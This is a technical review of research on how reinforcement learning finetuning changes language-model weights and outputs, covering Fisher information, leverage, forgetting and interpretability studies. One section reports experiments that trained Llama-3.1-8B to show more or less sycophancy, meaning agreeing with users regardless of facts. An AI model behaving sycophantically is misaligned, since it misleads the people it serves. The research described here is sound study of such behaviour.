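Zhang and colleagues approach the problem from the gradient. For each weight $\theta_i$, they define the diagonal Fisher information as

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\big[h_i(y)^2\big], \qquad h_i(y) = \frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_i}\log\pi_\theta(y),$$

averaged over prompts and the model's own answers. It is large when a small change in that one weight strongly affects the probability of typical answers. The expected RL gradient is the average of $(r - \bar r)\,h_i$, where $\bar r$ is the mean reward for the prompt. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

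$$|g_i| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(r-\bar r)^2\big]}\,\sqrt{F_i}.$$

For rewards of 0 and 1, the first factor is at most 0.5, so a weight with low Fisher information must have a small expected gradient.

SFT has a bound of the same form, but its first factor measures how far the example answers are from what the model would write. If the examples always use an answer to which the model gives a probability of 0.01, the factor is $\sqrt{1/0.01 - 1} \approx 9.9$, about 20 times RL's maximum. It can be many orders of magnitude larger for a long answer from another model. This gives the familiar-data explanation a mathematical basis, although a larger bound allows larger gradients without guaranteeing them.

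Zhang and colleagues tested whether Fisher information identifies useful weights by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics with a variant of GRPO. Before training, the 1% of weights with the highest Fisher information contained 47.4% of the weights with the largest gradients, compared with 1% expected by chance. Training only the top 0.1% of weights by initial Fisher information produced 85% of the improvement from full training, and training the top 5% produced 99%. Training random sets of the same sizes produced much less improvement.

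The overlap could come largely from noise. Zhang and colleagues estimated the gradient from 300 prompts, with eight answers to each. Even if the rewards were random, weights with large values of $h_i$ would tend to have large estimated gradients, because the estimate multiplies $h_i$ by the rewards. Repeating the measurement with the rewards shuffled among the answers would show how much of the overlap depends on what the model is learning.

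The poor results for random sets seem to conflict with Adewuyi and colleagues, who found that training a random 1% of the weights was enough. Their random sets needed a learning rate 100 times higher than full training. At any one learning rate, training should progress faster on weights with larger gradients, so a fair test of which weights can learn would tune the rate separately for each set.

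Zhang and colleagues also propose that most weights have such low Fisher information on the model's own text because a weight often affects the scores of likely tokens in similar ways. At each position, a weight's Fisher information is the variance of its effect on the scores of possible next tokens, with each token weighted by the model's probability for it. After "She drank a cup of", for example, a weight that raises the scores of "tea" and "coffee" equally hardly changes the choice between them. In support, they found that this variance was only 16% of what it was when all tokens were weighted equally, and 4% after 1,000 training steps.

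But the variance would also be low if the model were confident. When one token has a probability of 0.95, two tokens drawn at random from the model's distribution match at least 90% of the time, so the variance is small even if every token has a different response. Shuffling the responses among the tokens while keeping the probabilities fixed would separate the two causes.

The theory's main gap, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, is the step from small gradients to small weight changes. With plain gradient descent, a weight with a gradient 1,000 times smaller moves 1,000 times less. Adam largely removes this difference. A weight's expected gradient is at most proportional to $\sqrt{F_i}$, and its gradient noise is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{F_i}$. Adam divides the first by the second, so $F_i$ mostly cancels. The theory should therefore predict weight changes better under plain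 gradient descent than under Adam. Zhang and colleagues cite *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) as showing that the choice of optimizer strongly affects sparsity, which fits this reasoning.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Several of these explanations can be true together. The learning rate limits the size of each step, and the training data and rewards affect how well the steps add up. Fisher information helps explain how a small change in the weights can be enough to learn a task. The evidence is strongest for the learning rate, because researchers have varied it directly.

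Two of the theories make different predictions about where RL changes the weights. Zhu and colleagues expect RL to avoid sensitive parts of the network, while Zhang and colleagues find the largest gradients at sensitive weights. To compare the theories, a researcher could measure each weight's Fisher information before RL and how far the weight moves during RL in the fp32 master copy. The test should compare weights of similar size and cover both Adam and plain gradient descent.

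To explain the distance, the most useful experiment would train the same model in three ways: SFT on another model's correct answers, SFT on its own correct answers with new samples at every step, and RL. All three would use the same prompts, batch size, optimizer, learning rate and number of steps, with fp32 master weights. Besides the total displacement, the researcher should record

$$\frac{\|\Delta W\|}{\sum_t \|\delta_t\|},$$

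where $\delta_t$ is the weight change at step $t$. This ratio is 1 if every step points the same way and about 0.03 for 1,000 random steps of equal length.

If all three runs moved the weights equally far, the usual gap between SFT and RL would come from learning rates and training length. If SFT on the model's own answers moved them as little as RL did, and SFT on the other model's answers moved them much further, familiar data would be the better explanation. If only RL moved them a short distance, the cause would have to be something the other two runs lack, such as the negative advantages that push down wrong answers.

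## How can so small a change alter behaviour so much?

RL moves a model's weights by only about a thousandth of their norm, but in directions that affect the model's outputs unusually strongly. Shiromani measures this with a quantity called leverage, which compares a weight change's effect on the outputs with the average effect of a random change of the same size.

### From weights to outputs

At each position in a text, the model gives every possible next token a score and turns the scores into probabilities $p$. Suppose a weight change $\Delta$ raises the score of token $v$ by $s_v$. The new probabilities $p'$ are proportional to $p_v e^{s_v}$, and the KL divergence between new and old is

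$$\text{KL}(p' \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{p'}[s] - \ln \mathbb{E}_p[e^{s}].$$

If the score changes are small, the first term is approximately their mean plus their variance under $p$, and the second is their mean plus half their variance. Subtracting gives

$$\text{KL}(p' \,\|\, p) \approx \tfrac12 \text{Var}_p(s).$$

The mean drops out because raising every score equally leaves the probabilities as they were. For a small weight change, the scores move in proportion to $\Delta$, so the variance is a quadratic function of $\Delta$. Averaged over a text, the KL divergence is $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix from the previous section. Leverage is then

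$$\rho(\Delta) = \frac{\Delta^\top F \Delta \,/\, \|\Delta\|^2}{\text{average of } r^\top F r \,/\, \|r\|^2 \text{ over random directions } r}.$$

Suppose a model has two weights and is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no". Raising either weight by 0.01 raises the score of "yes" by 0.1. If training raises both weights by 0.01, the probability of "yes" goes from 50% to 55%, a KL divergence of 0.005. If training instead raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount, the effects cancel and the probability stays at 50%. Both changes have the same norm. Random changes of that size give an average KL of 0.0025. Raising both weights gives twice that average, a leverage of 2, while moving them in opposite directions has a leverage of 0.

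With two weights, leverage can't exceed 2. With billions of weights it can be enormous, because the upper limit is the number of weights.

### Leverage by training stage

Shiromani computed leverage for public models on about 51,000 tokens of web text, chat, mathematics and code, measuring each training stage's weight change from the checkpoint just before it. The last column compares the real change with copies in which each weight moves by the same amount as in the real change, but randomly up or down.

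| Stage | Models | Leverage | Effect relative to copies with random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late pretraining | Olmo 3 | 0.78–0.95 | 0.82–0.92 |
| SFT | Olmo 3 | 5.4–5.7 | 3.0–3.5 |
| RL-Zero | Olmo 3 | 388–1,508 | 354–1,226 |
| RLVR after DPO | Olmo 3, Tülu 3 | 410–665 | 264–533 |
| DPO | Olmo 3, Tülu 3, Zephyr | 378–22,570 | 489–9,844 |

One of Shiromani's own GRPO runs changed the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B by 0.095% of their norm, with a leverage of 294. A random change of that size would give an average KL of about 0.00009 per token, while the GRPO change gives about 0.026. If two tokens were equally likely, the random change would raise the probability of one from 50% to 50.7%, and the GRPO change would raise it to 61%.

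SFT can change a model's outputs more than RL does, even when RL has higher leverage. Starting from the same Olmo 3 base model, the Think SFT stage moved the weights 118 times as far as the RL-Zero run on mathematics. Under the quadratic approximation, SFT's KL would be about 14,000 times RL's if their leverage were equal. RL's leverage was about 130 times higher, which reduces the estimated ratio to about 100. The approximation is rough for a change as large as SFT's, but the gap is wide enough that SFT very probably changed the outputs more.

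The results are also evidence against the part of Zhu and colleagues' theory that says RL avoids sensitive directions, because RL's updates lie in directions hundreds of times more sensitive than average. Hoy and colleagues' comparison of GRPO with evolution strategies is further evidence against it.

### How the changes combine

Randomising the signs of a weight change tests whether its leverage comes from which weights change or from how the changes combine. The RL-Zero run on mathematics had 710 times the effect of a random change and 544 times the effect of its copies with random signs. Those copies had a leverage of only about 1.3, even though they changed exactly the same weights by the same amounts. The highest leverage of such copies for any stage after pretraining was about 4, for a DPO stage of Olmo 3.

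Most of the effect therefore depends on many weights moving in the right directions together, as in the two-weight example. Even an accurate map of which weights RL changed does not show those directions.

Small changes also matter, and discarding them as noise can remove most of RL's effect on the outputs. In the saved Tülu 3 8B model, 79% of the weights have the same value before and after the final RL stage. Shiromani removed every change of a single bf16 step, which raised the unchanged share to 93%, halved the norm of the change and reduced its leverage from 621 to 326. Because KL is proportional to leverage times squared norm, the remaining change had only about 13% of the original effect.

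### Leverage during training

The gap between SFT and RL in the first table is partly due to how far each method moved the weights. SFT starts with high leverage and loses it as the weights move, as these runs on Qwen2.5-0.5B show.

| Method | Learning rate | Relative displacement, first to last checkpoint | Leverage, first to last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.0000005 | 0.00024 to 0.0013 | 267 to 35 |
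| DPO | 0.000005 | 0.00091 to 0.0029 | 198 to 92 |
| GRPO | 0.000003 | 0.00040 to 0.00095 | 249 to 294 |
| GRPO | 0.00001 | 0.0013 to 0.0023 | 256 to 232 |

Early in training, SFT and GRPO have about the same leverage, but by a displacement of 0.0013, GRPO's is about seven times higher. The data could explain some of this difference, because the GRPO runs used mathematics problems and the SFT runs used general chat. At the 7B scale, the public RL models had 1.2 to 4.5 times the leverage of an SFT run at the same displacement, far less than the hundredfold gap between finished stages.

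DPO's leverage usually falls too, though it stayed level or rose in a version that averages over answer length. Leverage also depends on the recipe. Two DPO recipes that started from the same OLMo 2 1B checkpoint differed in leverage by a factor of about five at equal displacement.

Leverage was steadier during RL, staying between 480 and 620 across 13 public checkpoints from the RLVR stage of OLMo 2 1B, saved between steps 200 and 2,600. Shiromani notes that this fits Wang and colleagues' finding that weights move in nearly straight lines, since moving in a fixed direction keeps leverage nearly constant. But a random walk would also keep leverage constant if its steps always came from the same distribution, so the result is consistent with both.

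Pretraining is at the other extreme. Over 814 steps late in Olmo 3's pretraining, leverage on ordinary prose was between 3.9 and 15, but over 30,000 steps or more it was close to 1. Shiromani's explanation is that the loss rises steeply along sensitive directions, so training quickly settles the weights along them, while noise keeps pushing the weights in all directions. Shiromani's model predicts that distance grows somewhat faster than the checkpoints show, so it is only a partial account.

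Leverage measures change, whether or not the model improves. Because the formula squares the change, subtracting RL's weight change from the starting model would give exactly the same leverage as adding it. Shiromani's paper is also a single-author preprint, and its GRPO runs lasted only 150 steps on a small model.

### Dropping random parts of the change

Leverage also helps explain why most of a model's weight changes can be removed at random with little effect on its behaviour. DARE, a method used in merging models, keeps each weight's change with probability $p$ and divides the kept changes by $p$, so that the average stays the same. At $p = 0.01$, it removes 99% of the changes and multiplies the rest by 100.

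This adds a random error to each weight, independent of the errors in the others. Independent errors have no coordinated signs, so they affect the outputs about as much as the copies with random signs do. If $\rho_{\text{sign}}$ is the change's effect relative to those copies, the predicted damage, as a share of the KL that training produced, is

$$\frac{1-p}{p\,\rho_{\text{sign}}}.$$

For the RLVR stage of OLMo 2 1B, $\rho_{\text{sign}}$ is 474. Keeping 10% of the changes should cause damage of $0.9/(0.1 \times 474)$, or 1.9%, and Shiromani measured 2.0%. Keeping 1% should cause 21% damage, and the measured damage was 22%. For an SFT change with a $\rho_{\text{sign}}$ of 6, the predicted damage from keeping 10% would be 150%, well past the point where the method fails.

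The formula is less accurate elsewhere. In the DPO stage of the same model, the damage was 1.75 times the predicted amount. The result also doesn't mean that RL needed only 1% of its weight changes, because the changes that were kept were multiplied by 100. This makes the total change about ten times as long, but the extra length does little damage because most of it is in directions that hardly affect the outputs.

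### A few decisive tokens

Averaging KL over a text can hide large shifts at a few positions. Shiromani found that in the public RL and DPO models, the most affected 10% of positions account for 43% to 77% of the total effect.

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, looked at these positions directly. They took answers that RL models had written to problems from AIME 2024 and gave the base model and the RL model the same text up to each token. They then compared the two models' probabilities for the next token, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

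$$\text{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac12 \text{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac12 \text{KL}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac12(p+q),$$

which runs from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.69 for distributions with no token in common.

The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for Qwen2.5-32B trained with DAPO, and at over 98% for the same base model trained with SimpleRL, a GRPO recipe with tighter limits on how far the policy can move. SFT shifted many more positions.

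Finetuning can change many weights yet shift few tokens. If a weight change raises a token's score by 1 relative to the alternatives, a token with a probability of 50% rises to 73%, but one at 99% rises only to 99.6%. Even a change that affected every score would therefore be visible mainly where the model was undecided. Consistent with this, Meng and colleagues found that the model was already confident at most unshifted positions. But DAPO also overturned some confident predictions, so this can't be the whole explanation.

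Next, they tested whether the shifted tokens cause the gain in accuracy. One model wrote the answer, but the other model chose the next token wherever the two models' distributions differed by more than a threshold. The table gives the results for AIME 2024, counting only the replacements that produced a different token.

| Main writer | Model that chose the replacements | Tokens replaced per answer | Accuracy without replacements | Accuracy with replacements |
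|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

With a threshold of zero, the RL model would choose every token on which the two distributions differ, so some recovery was certain. The result is informative because so few replacements were enough. However, the procedure needs the RL model at every step to detect where the two disagree, so the base model did not find these positions on its own.

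Small differences in the accuracy of each decision compound over a long answer. Suppose a solution requires 30 correct decisions. A model that gets each one right 95% of the time solves the problem 21% of the time, while at 99% it solves the problem 74% of the time. In real solutions a model can recover from some mistakes, but the same compounding helps a modest shift in probabilities cause a large jump in accuracy.

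RL mostly promoted tokens that were already likely under the base model. At positions with a divergence above 0.1, the RL model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's top tokens at these positions had a probability below 1% under the base model. These rare cases could still matter for hard problems.

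Meng and colleagues also tracked the shifts across intermediate checkpoints of a DAPO run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Divergence grew throughout training, and it grew fastest at the positions where it was already largest. They conclude that the changes become more concentrated over time. But if divergence doubled at every position, the largest values would also grow most in absolute terms, even though concentration would stay the same. A better test would track the share of total divergence in the top few percent of positions.

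### Forgetting

If RL changes the outputs little outside the new task, the model should keep more of its old skills. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with either SFT or GRPO. The GRPO runs had no KL penalty. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, programming and instruction following.

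Researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between accuracy on a new task and earlier performance. As accuracy on the new task rose, RL models kept nearly all their earlier performance, while SFT models lost more and more of theirs. The difference was largest in mathematics. Learning rates ranged from 0.00001 to 0.00009 for SFT and from 0.00001 to 0.00005 for RL, so this comparison avoids the 40- or 50-fold gap in learning rates that affects many others.

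The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on prompts from the new task. For the language models, a quadratic fit of forgetting against this divergence had an $R^2$ of 0.71. To compare predictors more thoroughly, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small image classifier to tell even digits from odd ones and measured how well it still recognised clothing.

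| Predictor of forgetting in the image classifier | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL from the old outputs to the new | 0.96 |
| KL from the new outputs to the old | 0.93 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Weight change, largest singular value | 0.58 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |

Weight distance predicts forgetting poorly, as the differences in leverage would suggest. The low score for the Fisher-weighted distance is more surprising, because the full Fisher form, computed on the old task, approximates the KL divergence on that task. If the distance used only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, as is common, it left out the combined effects of weight changes, which account for most of RL's leverage.

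Shenfeld and colleagues also used the classifier to test directly what causes forgetting. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. Suppose the model sees a 4 and gives "0" a probability of 30%, "4" a probability of 20% and odd digits the other 50%. The always-correct distribution closest to the model's own keeps the ratio between "0" and "4", giving them 60% and 40%. Its KL from the old distribution is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. SFT that labels every even image "0" is just as accurate but has a KL of $\ln(1/0.3) \approx 1.20$. When the classifier was trained with SFT on the closest correct labels, it forgot even less than with RL, so forgetting depended on the distribution the model learned, not on whether the algorithm was RL.

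RL tends towards solutions closer to the original model because it reweights answers that the model already gives. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradient reaches the always-correct policy closest to its starting point under idealised conditions, which neural networks don't generally meet. In their chemistry experiments, training only on the model's own correct answers preserved old skills about as well as GRPO. SimPO also used wrong answers, but took all its text from other models, and it behaved like SFT. Learning from the model's own text was therefore more important than making wrong answers less likely.

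### Replications and objections

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reached the same conclusion across several tasks, model families and sizes. It also suggests that answers sampled only at the start of each epoch could preserve much of the benefit, even if they are not fully up to date. In robot control, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that replacing RL with SFT brought forgetting back, as did training all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter. RL alone was therefore not enough to prevent forgetting.

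The strongest objection concerns the SFT baseline. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that SFT causes far less forgetting when developers choose its settings to preserve old skills, and cites earlier work in which smaller learning rates reduced forgetting with little loss on the new task. The lowest SFT learning rate in the language-model experiments of *RL's Razor* was 0.00001, twice the rate used for the SFT stage of Tülu 3 8B. Testing lower rates, with enough training steps to reach the same accuracy, would show how much of RL's advantage remains.

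The effect of SFT also depends on which model serves as the teacher. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on answers from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen3 model, whose own answers were presumably closer to the teacher's. The Qwen3 SFT model even beat the RL models on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark outside its training data.

Other work questions whether KL on the new task predicts forgetting in general. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that KL measured on the old task limits how much performance on that task can fall. Limiting KL on the new task gives the same protection only if the two tasks' data are similar. For example, a model could keep its mathematics answers almost unchanged and still change how it writes code. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), which used the same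 3B model on science questions, also found that RL caused less forgetting than SFT, but that KL did not fully predict the forgetting.

The evidence on model size is mixed. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), safety and helpfulness scores fell as KL grew during finetuning on school mathematics, but they fell less in larger models. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the trade-off under SFT was essentially the same for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights. Both results can hold, because the first compares models at equal KL and the second compares them at equal accuracy on the new task.

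*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) tracked performance throughout SFT on tasks unlike the training data, then started RL from different SFT checkpoints. RL restored some of the performance that SFT had lost, but only when it started between SFT steps 420 and 1,200, and it generally did not beat the best earlier SFT checkpoint. Someone who compared only the final SFT and RL models would credit RL with a new ability that the model already had partway through SFT.

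## What do the changed weights do inside the model?

RL could improve a model by making it use its existing computations more often, or by building new ones. For example, suppose a base model can check an answer by substituting it back into the equation, but does so in only 2% of its solutions. If RL raises that share to 80%, it has made an existing computation more common. RL would have built a new computation if the model couldn't do the check at all before training and could afterward.

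### Evidence from repeated sampling

Most of the debate has relied on the models' answers. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, its chance of at least one correct answer in $k$ attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model with a 1% chance per attempt will solve the problem 92% of the time if it gets 256 attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that RL improves accuracy on a single attempt, but that base models catch up when the models are allowed many attempts. This implies that RL uncovers abilities the base model already has, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026).

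The main counterexample is *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), which trained a 1.5B model with RL for much longer than usual. On some tasks the base model never found a correct answer, however often it tried, while the RL model always did. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites both papers as opposing accounts of what RL does. ProRL's model, NV-ProRL, had one of the largest shares of changed weights in Zhu and colleagues' comparison.

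Du and colleagues also tested sampling on 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose its most likely next token, but got right after RL. The base model solved 23.5% of them on one sampled attempt, 91% within 16 attempts and all 29 within 64. These problems are easy, though, so the test had little chance of detecting a new ability.

Sampling can't settle whether the base model has the right computation. A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 1%. A correct final answer can come from a lucky guess or faulty working, so an occasional success doesn't prove that the model has the right computation either. Examining the weights and activations could help, because two models that give the same answers may compute them differently.

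### Why a small weight change fits both accounts

The small size of RL's weight change might seem to favour existing computations. But a small change can also create a new connection.

Take a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with weights of typical size 0.02, which gives it a norm of about 82. Pick a pattern $v$ in the input and a pattern $u$ in the output, both of length 1. The strength of the connection from $v$ to $u$ is $u^\top W v$, and in a random matrix it is typically about 0.02. Now suppose RL changes the matrix by 0.1% of its norm, or 0.082, all of it in one rank-1 piece:

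$$\Delta W = 0.082\, u v^\top.$$

This adds 0.082 to the connection, about four times the strength of a typical connection. In Cai and colleagues' DAPO model, the largest piece had only 19.3% of the norm of the change. The same share here would add 0.016, still close to the strength of a typical connection.

A change of this size could therefore link two parts of the network that barely interacted before, or strengthen a link that was already important. The high leverage of RL updates is compatible with both, since leverage measures how much the outputs change, not how the network produces them.

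### Paths through the network

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compares the paths that information takes through a model before and after training. Each attention or MLP block takes in the sum of the outputs of all earlier blocks, so the network can be drawn as a graph with an edge from each block to every later one. An edge is important if removing it would raise the model's loss.

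Removing every edge in turn would be too slow, so they used an approximation called edge attribution patching. If an earlier block adds the output $O$ to a later block's input $H$, the estimated rise in the loss $\mathcal{L}$ when $O$ is removed is

$$I = -\langle \nabla_H \mathcal{L},\, O\rangle.$$

For example, if $O = (2, 1)$ and the gradient is $(-0.1, 0.05)$, then $I = 0.2 - 0.05 = 0.15$. One forward and one backward pass give this number for every edge.

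They studied four pairs of models with about 7 billion weights, using mathematics problems that both models in a pair had solved with answers of similar length. The loss was low when the model gave high probability to the opening of its own answer. They computed the average size of the edge scores, their entropy (higher when the scores are more varied) and their kurtosis (higher when a few extreme edges dominate). The table gives the results on GSM8K for the longest opening they could measure.

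| Model pair | Training | Average edge score (× 10⁻⁴) | Entropy | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | GRPO | 5.76 → 6.52 | 0.137 → 0.323 | 402 → 249 |
| Mistral | PPO | 3.01 → 3.60 | 0.169 → 0.266 | 316 → 218 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | GRPO | 6.71 → 7.72 | 0.160 → 0.264 | 766 → 560 |
| Qwen2.5 | DPO | 4.94 → 4.90 | 0.114 → 0.128 | 781 → 673 |

Zhang, Hao and colleagues conclude that online RL strengthens more paths and makes their use more varied, while DPO has weaker and less consistent effects. They base the contrast on only one DPO pair of models, and it is less clear than they suggest. Kurtosis fell in all eleven of that pair's measurements, as it usually did under RL, and entropy rose in all four of the pair's GSM8K measurements. The RL results also have exceptions, since DeepSeekMath's average edge score on College Math fell at three of the four answer lengths.

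The average edge score is also hard to interpret. It multiplies a block's output by a gradient, so if the gradients grew by 15% everywhere, every edge would look 15% stronger even if the model used the same paths. The two models in a pair also wrote different answers, so some of the difference in their scores could come from the text. Running both models on the same text would remove that effect, but the scores would still only measure how important an edge is, not what it computes.

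Other circuit studies mostly suggest that finetuning reuses existing circuits. Park and colleagues (2025), as cited by *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, found that SFT and distillation brought new attention heads into use, while GRPO activated far fewer. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) reviews work in which finetuning strengthened an existing circuit for tracking entities, and work in which DPO left an unwanted ability in place but bypassed it. Neither the entity-tracking result nor the DPO result comes from online RL.

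### The geometry of a behaviour

In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked whether training changes the internal states associated with a behaviour or only how often the model enters them. They studied repetition, where a model gets stuck in a loop, and sycophancy, where it agrees with the user regardless of the facts.

For each behaviour, they trained a classifier to pick out a few dozen MLP units whose activity distinguished examples of the behaviour from other text. They then found the main directions in which these units' activity varied, and they call the small subspace formed by these directions a chart. Changing the activity along the chart changed how often the models repeated themselves, so the chart has some causal effect.

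If the columns of $U_0$ are the $k$ directions before training and those of $U_t$ are the directions at checkpoint $t$, the overlap is

$$S = \frac1k\,\|U_0^\top U_t\|_F^2,$$

the average squared cosine of the angles between the two subspaces. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are orthogonal. Two lines 30 degrees apart have an overlap of 0.75.

Wang, Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to show more or less of each behaviour. The average overlap with the starting model was 0.745 after SFT and 0.939 after DPO. Intermediate checkpoints show that overlap stayed high throughout DPO, so the chart had not moved away and later returned. They conclude that SFT tends to rewrite the geometry of a behaviour, while reward optimization mainly changes how the model uses it.

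This result is weak evidence about RL, because the reward-trained models in the controlled comparison were all trained with DPO on fixed pairs of answers. DPO also seems to have changed the behaviour very little. On the paper's two behaviour scores for sycophancy, the DPO run meant to increase it and the one meant to reduce it differed by less than 0.04 on each, while the two SFT runs differed by 0.44 and 0.32. Any method that hardly changes a behaviour is likely to leave its geometry unchanged. A fairer test would compare SFT, DPO and GRPO checkpoints that had changed the behaviour by the same amount.

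### Comparing features

A sparse autoencoder approximates a model's activations, the list of numbers at one point in the network, as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions, called features, are easier to interpret than the activations themselves. One feature might be active at the end of a step in a proof, and another whenever the text mentions money.

If researchers train a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint, feature 500 in one has no relation to feature 500 in the next. A crosscoder gets round this by learning one set of features for two models, with a separate direction in each model for every feature. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) used crosscoders for a base model $B$ and a reasoning model $R$, trained to minimise

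$$\sum_{i\in\{B,R\}}\|\hat a^{(i)}-a^{(i)}\|^2+\sum_k f_k\sum_{i\in\{B,R\}}\|d_k^{(i)}\|.$$

Here $\hat a^{(i)}$ is the reconstruction of the activations $a^{(i)}$, $f_k$ is the strength of feature $k$, and $d_k^{(i)}$ is its direction in model $i$. The highest-ranked features in this study promoted the word "Wait" and related tokens.

A crosscoder can only learn features that appear in its training text, so *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) used both 200 million tokens of reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and 200 million tokens of general text.

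A feature with a long direction in $R$ and a direction of length zero in $B$ may have existed before training, because the second term of the formula penalises length and can shrink a weak feature's direction to zero. Suppose a feature's strength is 1 when it is active, and its true size in one of the models is $a$. The length $w$ that minimises $(a-w)^2+w$ is $a-0.5$, or zero if $a$ is below 0.5. A feature that grew from 0.4 to 1.5 would then get a length of 0 in $B$ and 1.0 in $R$, so it would look new even though the base model already had it.

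*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) attributes the tool use that RL induces to one feature. Such a feature could turn on abilities that the model already had, so finding one doesn't show that RL created the skill.

### One dictionary for a whole run

Du and colleagues avoided the matching problem by training a single autoencoder on activations from the base model and all its RL checkpoints together. A feature then has the same direction at every step. If $\bar a_f(t)$ is the average activity of feature $f$ at checkpoint $t$, its drift over a run of $T$ steps is

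$$\Delta_f = \bar a_f(T)-\bar a_f(0).$$

They applied this to 13 checkpoints from a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. About ten features accounted for most of the change, which built up smoothly. The largest drift grew from 0.013 in layer 6 to 0.060 in layer 27, close to the output. The features that strengthened were active on arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas and the boundaries between steps. Those that weakened were active on the people, objects and units in the problem.

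To test whether these features affect behaviour, they added the strengthened directions to the base model's activations in layer 27, a technique called steering. They then measured how often the model put its answer inside the required tags and how often the answer was both correct and correctly tagged.

| Model | Answer in the required tags | Correct and in the tags |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.2% | 5.0% |
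| Base model with steering | 60.0% | 19.2% |
| After RL | 53.3% | 17.5% |

Steering matched RL on both measures. Accuracy changed much less when format was ignored, so most of the measured gain came from putting answers in a form the grader could read. According to the abstract, steering recovered around 80% of RL's gain, but by the scores in the table it recovered more than 100%.

In a longer run, by contrast, accuracy without regard to format rose from 30.0% to 40.8% after 2,000 more steps, which Du and colleagues count as a real improvement in reasoning. The reported percentages are all multiples of 1/120, so the test probably had 120 problems. The improvement would then be 13 problems, which is less than two standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent samples.

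The order of the changes is clearer. About 86% of the total strengthening of features happened in the first 50 steps, while the improvements linked to reasoning came more slowly. Comparing the model only before and after training would not have separated the two.

They also found a small set of features that the model needs for arithmetic. Removing these features substantially reduced the model's accuracy, but adding them to the base model recovered only a small part of RL's gain. Steering adds a constant direction, which may not be able to reproduce a computation that takes place over many tokens. It is therefore better suited to detecting simple changes, such as a switch in format, than changes in reasoning.

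### Tic-tac-toe

In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights to play a game simple enough to list every position and its best moves. They used GRPO and saved a checkpoint every 300 steps, up to step 2,240. The trained models chose a best move in 27% to 76% of positions. The original models did so in only 0.4% to 8.0%, even when the software forced them to use the required answer format, so learning the format can't explain most of the gain.

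The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the board from the model's activations. They scored each probe by its AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. In the middle layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probes for whose turn it was, how far the game had progressed and whether the position was legal had an AUC of 1.000 before and after RL training. Probes for three other properties had AUCs of about 0.86, 0.69 and 0.70, which also hardly changed. Nagar and Tan conclude that RL changes which of these concepts dominate the model's internal state, without adding or removing information about them.

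The second part of that conclusion is doubtful. The paper measured dominance by reducing the activations to a t-SNE plot and testing how well each property separated the boards along the plot's main axis. For game progression, training raised this score from 274 to 2,330 in layer 12, but the trained model's scores in layers 13, 14 and 15 were 412, 1,278 and 287. Neighbouring layers usually hold similar activations, so jumps this large suggest that the score depends heavily on how each plot happened to turn out. Repeating the plots with different random seeds would show how much of the rise is real.

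A causal test gives better evidence about which layers determine the model's move. Nagar and Tan took 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves. While the model processed one board, they replaced its activations at the answer position with those from the other board. With the replacement in layer 25 of 28, the model played the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without the replacement and 12 when the activations came from an unrelated board. The same replacement in layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect.

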